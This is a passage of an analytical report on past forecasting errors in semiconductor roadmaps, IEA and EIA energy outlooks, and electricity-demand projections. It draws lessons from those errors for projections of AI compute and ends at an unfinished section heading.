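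Gate length is the distance that current crosses inside a transistor, and shorter gates switch faster. Updating the roadmap made its gate-length projection less accurate. The 1999 edition projected a printed gate of 30 to 32 nm in 2011. Gates then shrank unusually fast for a couple of years, and the 2001 edition revised the projection to 25 nm in 2010 and 18 nm in 2013. The 2011 edition lists 35 nm for its own year. The 1999 projection was off by about 10%, whereas the 2001 projection, which extrapolated from the years of fast shrinkage, was too small by more than a third.

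The projected end of the trend also changed abruptly. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* (2013) projected that flat scaling, the shrinking of transistors laid side by side on the chip's surface, would reach fundamental limits towards 2028, and its tables showed gate length continuing to shrink. The next edition, published for 2015 and the last of the series, projected that gate length would stop shrinking in 2021. Anyone who had relied on the long-range columns of the 2013 tables lost about seven years of projected progress.

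### Two technologies that missed their dates

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography entered production years later than the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) projected. EUV machines print chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, down from 193 nm in earlier machines. In 2011 the ITRS lithography group agreed that EUV would be used for memory in 2013 and for processors in 2015. The 2011 edition calls EUV "the official hope of the industry" for continuing Moore's law, and reports that it was late because manufacturers lacked powerful enough light sources, sensitive enough coatings and defect-free masks, which carry the pattern for each printing step. In 2013 the ITRS still described EUV as the leading candidate for coming generations. Samsung began making logic chips with it in 2018, three years after the date projected for processors, and TSMC followed in 2019.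 Memory makers began using it in about 2020, roughly seven years after the projected date.

Manufacturers kept shrinking chip features despite the delay of EUV by using the older light to print each dense layer in two or more passes, which the ITRS expected almost to double the cost of lithography. According to a consultancy's model in the 2011 edition, a two-year delay in bringing EUV to processors would raise the peak number of masks needed for one chip from 65 to nearly 80. Similarly, SEMATECH's lithography workshop in the late 1980s had listed X-rays as an option for 0.35-micrometre features, but chip makers found that they could extend existing optical methods to that size.

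Chip makers faced no such deadline for moving to larger wafers. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, so a factory can make more chips with each pass through its machines. The 2001 edition scheduled 450 mm wafers for 2013. The 2009 edition moved this to 2014 to 2016, and the 2011 edition narrowed it to 2015 to 2016. By then Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and IBM had announced a joint programme worth $4.4 billion, and suppliers had agreed on standards for the carriers and loading ports. The 2013 edition still listed the transition as a future challenge. Chip makers never made the transition and still use 300 mm wafers in 2026.

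The earlier change to 300 mm wafers had happened on the schedule in the 1994 roadmap. A forecaster in 2001 could therefore cite a good record on wafer size, but it was based on only one transition.

### Why the errors went both ways

A roadmap helps bring about what it predicts. Suppliers need to deliver trial versions of new tools and materials two to three years before the first chips go into production, and a shared date lets them avoid being ready years before or after their customers. The ITRS conceded that its roadmap was "to a certain extent" a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies measured themselves against it.

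In the 1990s the chip industry met its roadmap targets early, because a company that merely kept to the schedule had no advantage over its rivals. According to the roadmap's 2001 edition, companies often treated the targets as dates to beat in order to lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. A company later beat the roadmap's revised date for multi-gate transistors, which surround the current with the gate on several sides to reduce leakage. The 2001 edition projected that they might enter manufacturing by about 2007, and later editions moved the date back to 2015. A leading company announced production in 2011, about four years after the first date and four years before the second.

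The case of 450 mm wafers shows the limit of coordination. The participants had shared dates, standards and money, but in 2011 they were still analysing the return on the investment and how to fund it. A roadmap can save companies from waiting for each other, but it can't make an investment worthwhile if they have a cheaper way to get the same result.

The clock speed forecasts were wrong because of physical limits. Transistor size, voltage, power and frequency had changed together for decades, and the forecasters assumed all four trends would continue. When voltage stopped falling, the other three trends could not all continue, and frequency fell behind its earlier trend. Designers used the extra transistors for more processor cores, larger on-chip memories and specialised circuits. By 2013, according to the ITRS, the main aim of chip design had changed from raising performance to reducing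 power.

### Node names kept to a schedule that chips did not

The ITRS originally defined a "technology node" by a physical measurement, the half-pitch of memory chips, and each node was about 0.7 times the size of the one before. Even then, the node didn't match the half-pitch of processors, which was 150 nm in 2001 when the node was 130 nm. Companies then began announcing new nodes by their own criteria. The ITRS stopped using the term, and the 2011 edition explains that a single number had become misleading because different parts of a chip were shrinking at different rates.

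The names of chip generations kept shrinking at the old rate after they stopped matching a measurement on the chip. Starting from 130 nm in 2001 and multiplying by 0.7 every two years gives about 3 nm in 2023. TSMC began producing what it calls 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022, almost exactly on schedule. The finest wires on these chips have a half-pitch of around 12 nm. If the half-pitch were 3 nm, the wires would be four times finer, and 16 times as many features would fit in the same area.

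Node names have fit the old two-year trend for more than twenty years, but this is not evidence that the trend held, because companies choose the names and know what the trend requires. The definition of Moore's law has also changed. The 1994 roadmap used a fourfold increase every three years, which equals a doubling every 18 months, and the 2001 edition also gives 18 months. The 2011 edition gives "roughly every 24 months". Over ten years, doubling every 18 months produces a hundredfold increase, while doubling every 24 months produces a 32-fold increase, so a statement that Moore's law held for a decade can hide a threefold error.

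### Did total performance keep to the trend?

People who work with long technology trends often argue that a technology's overall progress is easier to predict than progress on its individual parts, because engineers who get stuck on one part turn to another. The chip industry's roadmaps offer a rough test of this claim.

For a high-performance processor, the 2001 edition of the ITRS projected an eightfold increase in transistors from 2001 to 2010 and a 6.8-fold increase in clock frequency. Multiplying the two gives a 55-fold increase, as a crude measure of computing capacity. If transistor counts kept to plan and the clock reached only 3.6 GHz, the increase was 17-fold. The ITRS also noted that instructions per second had historically doubled every 1.5 to 2 years, or 23 to 64 times over nine years, so the 17-fold increase was below even the low end of the historical trend. Annual growth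 in the measure fell from a planned 56% to 37%, a milder slowdown than the clock's drop from 24% to 9%, but the projection for 2010 was still 3.2 times too high. To make up for the missing clock speed, designers had to get more work out of each transistor and each cycle.

Between 2010 and 2022, chip performance in the kind of arithmetic that AI uses grew faster than doubling every 18 months. Nvidia's main data centre chip of 2010 could perform about 10¹² operations per second at 32-bit precision, and the H100 of 2022 performs about 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision. This is a thousandfold increase in 12 years, whereas doubling every 18 months would have given a 256-fold increase. Part of the gain came from lower precision and from using about three times as much power. The rest came from smaller transistors and from circuits built for multiplying matrices, a task that splits easily into thousands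 of parallel pieces. Programs that must run their steps one after another sped up much less over the same period.

Memory is a counterexample. The 1992 roadmap forecast that a memory chip in 2001 would hold 1 gigabit on 500 square millimetres of silicon. The chips in volume production that year held half a gigabit on 127 square millimetres. Makers had packed the bits twice as densely as planned but made the chip a quarter of the planned size, so the two errors partly cancelled out. By 2007 the shortfall was much larger, with the standard chip holding about 1 gigabit instead of the planned 16. Feature size was four years ahead of schedule, but capacity fell behind largely because buyers wanted cheap bits and smaller chips cost less to make.

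The argument that overall progress can continue when one part stalls holds only where a substitute exists and somebody will pay for it. The argument is also easy to abuse, because forecasters who choose the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that stayed on trend, such as transistors for one decade and matrix arithmetic for the next.

### Reading AI chip projections in this light

Dean's forecast of a 1.35x yearly gain in chip efficiency should survive the failure of any one technique, because designers can substitute another, which they could not do to meet a forecast of gate length. Some past substitutions were one-off gains, however. Each step from 32-bit to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic can roughly double a chip's speed, but at most two halvings remain after 4 bits. Extrapolating a growth rate that includes these steps means assuming that designers will find other gains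 of the same size.

Projections for memory and packaging, the scarce inputs in Dean's model, need a wider margin of error than projections for the chip as a whole. Makers of high-bandwidth memory add capacity by stacking memory chips instead of using the dense single chips that the old roadmaps promised. Dean subtracts some growth because taller stacks are harder to build, and the history of memory capacity suggests he was right to.

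Whether a roadmap is too cautious or too optimistic may depend on what suppliers have to do. The industry's shared schedule was too cautious when companies already knew how to proceed and were racing each other, as they were when shrinking chip features in the 1990s, but too optimistic when progress needed a new kind of machine or wafer. TSMC's plan to expand packaging capacity 1.6x a year looks more like the first case, since it repeats something the company already does. But many chip makers competed to pull dates forward in the 1990s, whereas TSMC has no close competitor in the most advanced logic and so has less reason to beat its own guidance.

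The roadmaps also gave almost no information about quantity, which a compute projection needs. They forecast the year the first companies would start production, but not how many chips the world would make. The ITRS did report that a new leading-edge technology historically grew to 20 to 30% of the industry's capacity within a year. This suggests that factories can adopt a process quickly once it works. But AI also needs total capacity to grow, and the figure doesn't show how fast that can happen.

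The 1994 roadmap was off by about one year for every three years it looked ahead. With a similar error, a three-year projection of AI compute would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.25, assuming Dean's growth rate of 2.25x a year. The clock speed forecasts show that the error can be larger when a trend breaks, and that experts may take several editions to accept the break. A forecaster can catch part of such an error early by comparing the projection for the current year with chips already on sale.

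## Why did energy agencies get solar and coal wrong?

The chip industry's roadmaps gave dates but hardly any quantities, whereas energy agencies have projected quantities for long enough that anyone can check the results. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the World Energy Outlook each year, with figures for how much generating capacity of each type the world might have decades ahead. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistical agency, does the same for the United States in its Annual Energy Outlook. Both agencies projected far too little solar power, and the EIA projected too much coal power in nearly every edition. They were much more accurate on total energy demand.

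### A flat line with a rising start

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections from 13 editions of the IEA's outlook against actual installations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he found that every edition since 2002 had assumed yearly additions would hardly grow or would shrink. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly flat additions from there.

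The IEA's 2010 outlook assumed that the world would install less than 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar a year. That would have brought the total to about 85 GW by the end of 2017, but the actual total was 402 GW, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). In 2015 the IEA projected 1,405 GW for 2050, but the world already had 1,610 GW in 2023, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). Even starting from zero, installing about 40 GW a year would have been enough to reach 1,405 GW in 35 years, and the world added 99 GW in 2017 alone.

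The IEA's 2018 outlook projected that annual solar additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). They passed 600 GW in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. The IEA had also projected little growth in annual additions for renewables as a whole. pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015) notes that the 2015 outlook put them at 144 GW a year through 2040, compared with 130 GW in 2014.

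Projections that hold yearly solar additions flat fall behind quickly. From 2017 to 2025, additions grew by about 25% a year. At that rate, a flat projection misses half of what the world installs over five years and three-quarters of what it installs over ten. If AI chip production grew 2.23x a year, as Dean projects, assuming flat production would miss 84% of the chips made in the next three years.

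The IEA did much better on total energy demand. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, and report in pv magazine that the demand projections were largely accurate. But almost any method can extend a straight line, and Roger Pielke observes from the same data in *Hits and Misses* that demand rose in almost a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic.

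If the total is about right and solar is far too low, something else must be too high. Sven Teske, who reviewed the outlooks from 2000 to 2020 for the University of Technology Sydney, found that the IEA had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a power plant and buries it. In the 2010 edition, the IEA expected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, a third more than the 353 GW that DW gives for that date. Teske also found that the IEA left out some technologies, including offshore wind, until they already supplied significant amounts of electricity.

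The IEA has revised its coal projections both down and up. By Pielke's reading of the LUT data, the 2006 to 2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal power, which the IEA had cut substantially by 2010 and cut deeply again from 2020 to 2022. Then in 2024 it raised its projection for coal power in 2030 by nearly 900 terawatt-hours (TWh). Evans and Viisainen attribute this to electricity demand, which the IEA had revised up by 1,700 TWh while adding only 1,000 TWh of solar. The increase in coal more than covered the remaining 700 TWh.

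### The EIA's audit of itself

The EIA regularly compares its old projections with what happened. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers the Reference case, each outlook's main projection, in editions back to 1994. The comparison for power generation by source starts with the 2007 edition, because wind and solar together produced less than 1% of American electricity before then.

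| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Gas generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |

Unbiased projections would be too high about half the time. Only those for nuclear generation come near that. Coal is the furthest from it, with all but about one in 45 projections too high. For gas, the EIA says in its text that the projections exceeded actual generation, but its table shows that more than nine in ten did not, and another passage in the same text matches the table.

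Percentage errors make underestimates look smaller than overestimates, because a projection can't be more than 100% below the outcome but can be any percentage above it. If a projection is 46% too low, the outcome is almost 1.9 times the projection. If it is 49% too high, the projection is about 1.5 times the outcome. The typical solar error was therefore clearly larger than the typical coal error when measured as a ratio, although the table shows a slightly larger average percentage error for coal.

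The averages also mix projections for the coming year with projections for more than a decade ahead. If solar generation grows 30% a year and each edition assumes 20%, the projection is 8% too low after one year, 33% after five and 55% after ten. An average of these errors doesn't describe any one horizon well, and it gives more weight to short horizons because recent editions can only be checked against the few years since they came out. The EIA publishes the spread of its errors for each horizon separately, which forecasters need to calculate a prediction interval.

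### What replaced American coal

The EIA's coal projections missed by an average of 513 billion kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 281 billion for gas, 74 billion for wind and 38 billion for solar. Nearly all the coal projections were too high and nearly all the gas projections were too low, so unexpected gas power equaled more than half of the coal error. The wind and solar errors together equaled about a fifth of it. Much of the remainder probably reflects electricity sales, which were lower than the EIA expected in most years.

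The EIA overestimated US coal use mainly because it underestimated gas production. From about 2008, longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing let drillers extract gas from shale much more cheaply. According to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (March 2026), gas production grew faster than in nearly all of the agency's cases, and the cheap gas pushed coal out of power stations in the 2010s. Environmental regulation sped up coal plant closures in the 2020s. Coal use fell faster than in the Reference case and most of the alternative cases.

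The EIA publishes alternative cases to show how uncertain its Reference case is. Its High Oil and Gas Supply case assumes more abundant resources and faster technical progress, yet in some years actual gas production exceeded even that case's projection. Every Reference case from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would remain a net importer of petroleum through 2020, but the country became a net exporter in late 2019, less than two years after the 2018 edition came out.

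The EIA varied the right things, how much shale gas there was and how fast drilling improved, but chose too narrow a range. A compute forecaster can make the same mistake with a high case that is only somewhat faster than the central one.

### Five explanations

Both agencies blame policy first. The EIA's Reference case assumes that current laws stay in place and that policies with end dates expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the tax credits for wind and solar, so the Reference case projections for them were too low each time. The IEA makes a similar argument in the Q&A accompanying its *World Energy Outlook 2020*. It says its projections reflected policies in place or proposed at the time, and governments then adopted stronger ones. China, for example, dramatically raised its solar targets after 2007.

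Frozen policy explains part of the error. Koomey compared the IEA's scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 editions to see how much difference policy made. The main scenario, which assumed that governments would renew expiring policies, had additions of around 100 GW a year for two decades. The scenario with much stronger climate policies had about twice the additions by 2040, or roughly 200 GW a year. The world installed three times that much in 2025 without adopting those policies. According to the LUT researchers, even the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040, close to what the world installed in 2025. Frozen policy also can't explain the error on shale gas, where the surprise was in drilling.

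Costs explain more of the solar error. When the total number of panels ever made doubles, the price of a panel falls by a fairly steady percentage. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig 2017) puts it at about 23%. Cheaper panels sell faster, which brings the next doubling forward. A model that sets this percentage too low therefore underestimates sales, which makes it underestimate later price falls even more. Koomey points out that the IEA's projection of flat annual additions doesn't fit this pattern. Adding 100 GW a year to the 402 GW of 2017 would multiply the total by six in twenty years, or 2.6 doublings. At his figure of 20 to 25% per doubling, the cost would fall by about half, and annual sales seem unlikely to stay flat after such a fall.

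The IEA's figures for current costs were also out of date. The trade magazine PES reported that the outlook put solar power in the United States and Europe at 23 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012, two to three times the market price. Creutzig and his colleagues entered the actual growth and costs of solar into REMIND, a model of the world's energy system and economy, and revised how it handled learning. Solar then supplied 30 to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, depending on how far costs could fall, compared with 5 to 17% in an earlier set of scenarios for the UN climate panel. The two results come from different models, so costs may not account for the whole gap.

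A third possibility is that modellers built in limits on how fast a new technology could grow. Koomey recalls that he and his colleagues found three layers of such limits in the 1999 version of the EIA's model, and that these kept wind power out even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. He only suspects something similar at the IEA. He adds that such a limit should start to matter as solar takes a larger share of the grid, whereas in the IEA's projections growth stopped in the first year.

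That objection may also apply to compute projections that slow down soon after their data end. Unlike the IEA's flat line, the slowdown in *Europe 2031* is gradual, and the paper attributes it to a physical limit, the number of EUV lithography machines. That explanation could still be wrong, but readers can check how many machines there are.

Poor data explain only a small part of the errors. The Energy Watch Group, an advocacy organisation, found that the IEA's 2015 outlook relied on old figures and ignored the market growth of 2014. The EIA lacked detailed data on solar systems smaller than 1 megawatt before 2014, and says this contributed to its errors. But old data make a forecast start too low, and the IEA corrected its starting point every year, so the growth it projected from there was the larger problem. The EIA's estimates of grid-connected solar capacity from 2009 to 2015 were also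 about 4% or more above those of the industry's own association.

The last explanation is institutional bias. Teske sees a consistent bias towards futures that disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible, and told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". The nuclear claim is hearsay, but the IEA did project a coal boom in 2006 to 2008 while holding solar flat, which fits his view. Two facts count against bias as a general explanation. Greenpeace, which had good reason to favour solar, also underestimated it. Creutzig found that Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 had growth slowing to between 24 and 32% a year, and actual growth was faster. The EIA, whose analyses are independent of the rest of the government by law, also underestimated American oil and gas, which a bias towards fossil fuels would not explain.

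Solar panels and shale wells are very different, but producers were rapidly getting better at making both. Forecasters expected this improvement to slow, and it didn't. They also assumed that government policy would stay the same, which made the solar error worse. Political pressure may have affected the figures for nuclear power and coal, but the errors on solar and gas would probably have occurred without it.

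### "Not a forecast"

The IEA's more basic reply to its critics is that it never made a forecast. Asked which of its scenarios shows what will happen, the agency answers "None of them." It describes its main scenario as a mirror that shows governments where their current plans lead. The EIA also says its projections show what would happen under given assumptions.

The reply is only partly fair, because the evidence on costs suggests that solar would have grown faster than the IEA projected even if policies had stayed the same. It is fair in that, if the IEA projects 85 GW of solar under today's policies and governments then change those policies, a higher total doesn't by itself show that the projection was wrong. The projection may even have helped persuade governments to act.

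The direction of a forecaster's revisions is stronger evidence than the number of editions that were too low. One surprise, such as China's solar boom, makes all the earlier editions wrong together, whereas each revision reflects new information. A forecaster who has used all the available evidence can't know whether the next revision will be up or down, because any foreseeable change would already be in the forecast. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, twelve increases in a row, as between thirteen editions, would occur once in 4,096 tries. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore means that the forecaster keeps leaving something out.

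A scenario may leave something out deliberately. An agency that assumes unchanged policy while governments keep strengthening it will revise its projections upwards every year, and it can truthfully say that it followed its own rules. That defence works for any single edition, but it doesn't justify keeping the assumption for more than a decade after the results have shown which way it errs, at least not without telling readers how large the error has been. A renewable energy programme within the IEA had examined the outlooks up to 2013, and CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014) publicised the results. The EIA has done better, because it publishes its errors and states in which direction assuming unchanged laws skews its projections.

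Readers use scenarios as forecasts anyway. When the IEA's 2025 outlook offered its widest range of scenarios so far, many people asked which was most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. Someone planning a power grid or forecasting when advanced AI will arrive needs to know which scenario is most likely.

Compute projections can make a mistake similar to assuming that energy policy won't change. A forecaster who counts only the factories and power plants that companies have already announced leaves out everything they will announce next year. Dean avoided this by assuming that suppliers would exceed their published plans, whereas Epoch AI's electricity estimate relied on what utilities and analysts expected. People who use these projections can look for the problem by checking whether each new version is higher than the last.

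### Are the forecasts still too low?

The IEA also publishes a yearly renewables report that it calls a forecast, so it can't defend those numbers as mere scenarios. They were still far too low, even though the report looks only about five years ahead. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) criticised the IEA's market forecasts for having long fallen well short of actual installations. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reported signs that the agency had begun to take solar seriously.

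The IEA's 2022 forecast of renewable growth was too low, even after two large upward revisions. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three successive forecasts of the renewable capacity that the world would add from 2022 to 2026. The IEA expected 1,092 GW in its 2020 forecast, 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022, citing the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine for the last increase. Actual additions were 560 GW in 2023, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts them at 800 GW in 2025, up 16%, which implies about 690 GW in 2024. The world therefore added about 2,050 GW in those three years, more than the highest forecast for all five.

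Since then the revisions have changed direction. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast of renewable growth for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW according to TaiyangNews. IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025) attributes the cut mainly to policy changes in China and the United States, where the IEA almost halved its forecast. The IEA's short-run forecast for solar was close. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of growth in 2025. The result was slightly over 600 GW, though three-quarters of the year had passed when the IEA published the forecast.

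The following year's cut was larger. China had replaced fixed prices for solar power with competitive auctions in June 2025, and its solar additions fell almost 55% in the first nine months of 2026. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects the world to add 733 GW of renewables in 2026, 11% less than in 2025 and the first fall in over two decades. BloombergNEF, a private research firm, also cut its forecast for solar in 2026, from 649 GW in August to 556 GW at the end of November. This was its third cut of the year, according to *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026).

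The Chinese slump supports the agencies' view that policy strongly affects solar installations, and for most of the past two decades policy happened to increase them. The slump also shows the risk of correcting for a known bias. Raising the IEA's 2026 figures because its earlier ones were always too low would have made the forecast worse.

Over the longer term, the IEA is again forecasting flat annual solar additions. It expects 3.6 TW of new solar over the six years from 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), or 600 GW a year, about the same as in 2025. This time the IEA can cite an actual decline in the largest market. It is also no longer simply repeating official plans, since it expects China to exceed its 2030 wind and solar target by almost 30%. Whether the new forecast is too low depends largely on how fast other countries adopt cheap panels, and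 the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

One forecast from 2022 erred in the opposite direction from the rest. The IEA expected renewables to overtake coal as the world's largest source of electricity by early 2025. In 2025 Carbon Brief reported that the agency had moved the date to 2026, and TaiyangNews reports that the IEA's 2026 update still gives that year. The world had built far more renewable capacity than the IEA expected, but electricity demand had also grown, and coal plants kept running to meet it. An AI timeline forecast can likewise underestimate the supply of compute and still give too early a date for the results expected from it.

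## How accurate were forecasts of electricity demand?

The EIA's projections of total US electricity sales were fairly accurate, but forecasts for one region or one use of electricity have been much less accurate. In the 1970s, utilities in the Pacific Northwest began building five nuclear reactors to meet demand that did not materialise. Later forecasters greatly overestimated how much electricity computers would use. When data centres began to use much more electricity, the researchers who had corrected those overestimates were projecting almost no growth.

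### Five reactors, one finished

Seventeen public utilities formed the Washington Public Power Supply System in 1957 to build power plants together. They worked closely with the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams. The region's demand had grown 7% a year for two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, and forecasters assumed it would keep growing at that rate, which doubles demand about every ten years. The region was running out of places to build dams, and in 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan to build 20 nuclear and two coal plants by 1990.

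In the early 1970s, many of the utilities were too small to employ forecasters, so Bonneville made their forecasts for them, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body. The utilities sent these forecasts to an industry committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. The total was therefore partly Bonneville's own opinion, though it looked like the combined judgement of many utilities. Compute projections that all rely on one supplier's guidance can likewise agree without being independent.

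The forecasters also ignored price, because power was so cheap in the Northwest that they expected customers to accept increases without using less. But the estimated cost of the five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981, and between 1979 and 1983 Bonneville raised its rates to more than six times their earlier level. Growth in demand had already departed from its earlier trend after the energy shocks of the mid-1970s, and the higher rates gave customers another reason to cut back. The forecast therefore contributed to its own error, because the utilities built reactors to meet the expected growth and the cost of the reactors discouraged that growth.

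A better forecast was available in 1976 from *Energy 1990*, an independent study that Seattle had commissioned. It predicted that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive and that conservation could replace new plants. Seattle decided not to join the project to build the fourth and fifth reactors, but 88 other utilities joined in the same month. At about this time, the industry committee cut its growth forecast from 4.9% to 3.9% a year, which lowers projected demand by only 9% after ten years. Its forecasts for the 1970s were too high by as much as 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, the output of half to one and a half reactors.

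The Supply System abandoned the fourth and fifth reactors in 1982 and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, the largest municipal default in US history at the time. It also stopped building the first and third, which were 65% and 76% complete. Only the second reactor went into operation, in 1984, and Bonneville will be paying off the debt until 2044.

The demand forecast was one of several causes. Builders worked from unfinished designs and had to redo much of the work. By 1981, 45 cents of every new dollar the Supply System borrowed went to interest on its earlier loans. Bonneville concluded that year that the last two reactors would not be needed until the 1990s, about a decade later than planned, and the Supply System's debt was too expensive for it to wait that long.

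### Half the grid for the internet

In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article along with the two men's long argument about it. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. They said it was reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade.

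Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, checked the first of these estimates. *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) goes through a longer report by Mills item by item and replaces his assumptions with measurements where the researchers had them.

| Use of electricity | Mills (TWh a year) | LBNL (TWh a year) | Main correction |
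|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Several websites share one server |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, and fewer hours online |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | Lower power per router |
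| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | A fifth of the electricity per computer |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Some of the corrections were guesses, such as the assumption of five websites per server, and the researchers called their figures preliminary. But every item in Mills's estimate was too high, by a factor of 3 to 25, and no plausible change to the guesses would bring the total back up to his figure. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) gives a fuller count, which put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity, compared with Mills's 13%. Koomey also pointed out that national electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year since then, while internet use was growing rapidly. Mills had published his report through the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association.

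The growth forecast was not examined in the memo, and it can be assessed separately from the error in the starting level. Huber and Mills said that total electricity use was growing about 3% a year. For the digital share to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years, digital use would have had to grow about 18% a year. Starting from Koomey's 3%, the same growth would have produced a share of only about 12%. Actual growth was much slower. Koomey later calculated that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to Trellis. That figure leaves out desktop computers and telephone networks, but adding them would not bring it close to half.

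Huber and Mills acknowledged efficiency gains, such as a new Cisco router that carried 16 times as much data as its predecessor on the same power, but argued that demand was growing faster. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst and longtime advocate of efficiency, agreed that the outcome depended on which grew faster. He thought it was increasingly likely to be efficiency, and he was right for the next decade and a half.

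### More computing on the same electricity

US data centres nearly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. From 2005 to 2014, their use rose about 29%, with nearly all of the increase before 2010, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016). If the earlier growth rate had continued, use would have more than tripled over those nine years.

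Researchers kept publishing high projections anyway. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, of the telecommunications company Huawei, projected that data centres, networks and consumer devices would use about 21% of the world's electricity in 2030, and 51% in their worst case. They combined forecasts of data traffic with assumptions about how quickly the electricity needed per unit of data would fall. In the worst case, efficiency improved slowly while traffic kept growing fast.

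Nobody can check projections for 2030 yet, but Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues studied the years from 2010 to 2018 in a 2020 paper in *Science*. They found that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010. Computing demand grew more than sixfold, according to an account of Koomey's work by PTC (2022), a telecommunications association. The electricity needed for each unit of computing must therefore have fallen by more than 80%.

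One reason was better chips. Another was virtualisation, software that lets one server do the work of several. In 2010 the average American server ran at 14% of its capacity, and an idle server still drew 59% of its maximum power. If power rises in a straight line with workload, as Shehabi and colleagues assumed, ten such servers use the same power as 6.5 servers at full capacity. Moving their work to three servers, each running at 47% of capacity, cuts this to the equivalent of 2.3 servers at full capacity, a saving of 64%.

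Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to the cloud, which runs in very large data centres with better cooling. In 2014, a typical server room used 2.5 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers, while a very large data centre used 1.2. Moving the three servers to a very large data centre would halve their electricity use again. Together, the two changes would cut it by more than 80%, even with the same chips.

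Shehabi and colleagues estimated that if US data centres had stopped making these improvements in 2010, they would have needed 170% more electricity in 2020 than the researchers projected. Chips still improve in this calculation, but their gains in speed and in efficiency cancel each other out, so the difference comes from how companies ran their equipment.

Forecasters missed much of this because they focused on the growing part of the industry. UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* summarises a later paper by Masanet and Koomey, who point out that electricity use grew quickly at many cloud companies while it fell at the older data centres they were replacing. Anyone who applied the cloud companies' growth rate to the whole industry counted the same work twice. Masanet and Koomey also warn against assuming that electricity use rises in proportion to data traffic. A network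 uses most of its electricity just to stay on, so extra traffic adds little.

### The growth that LBNL did not project

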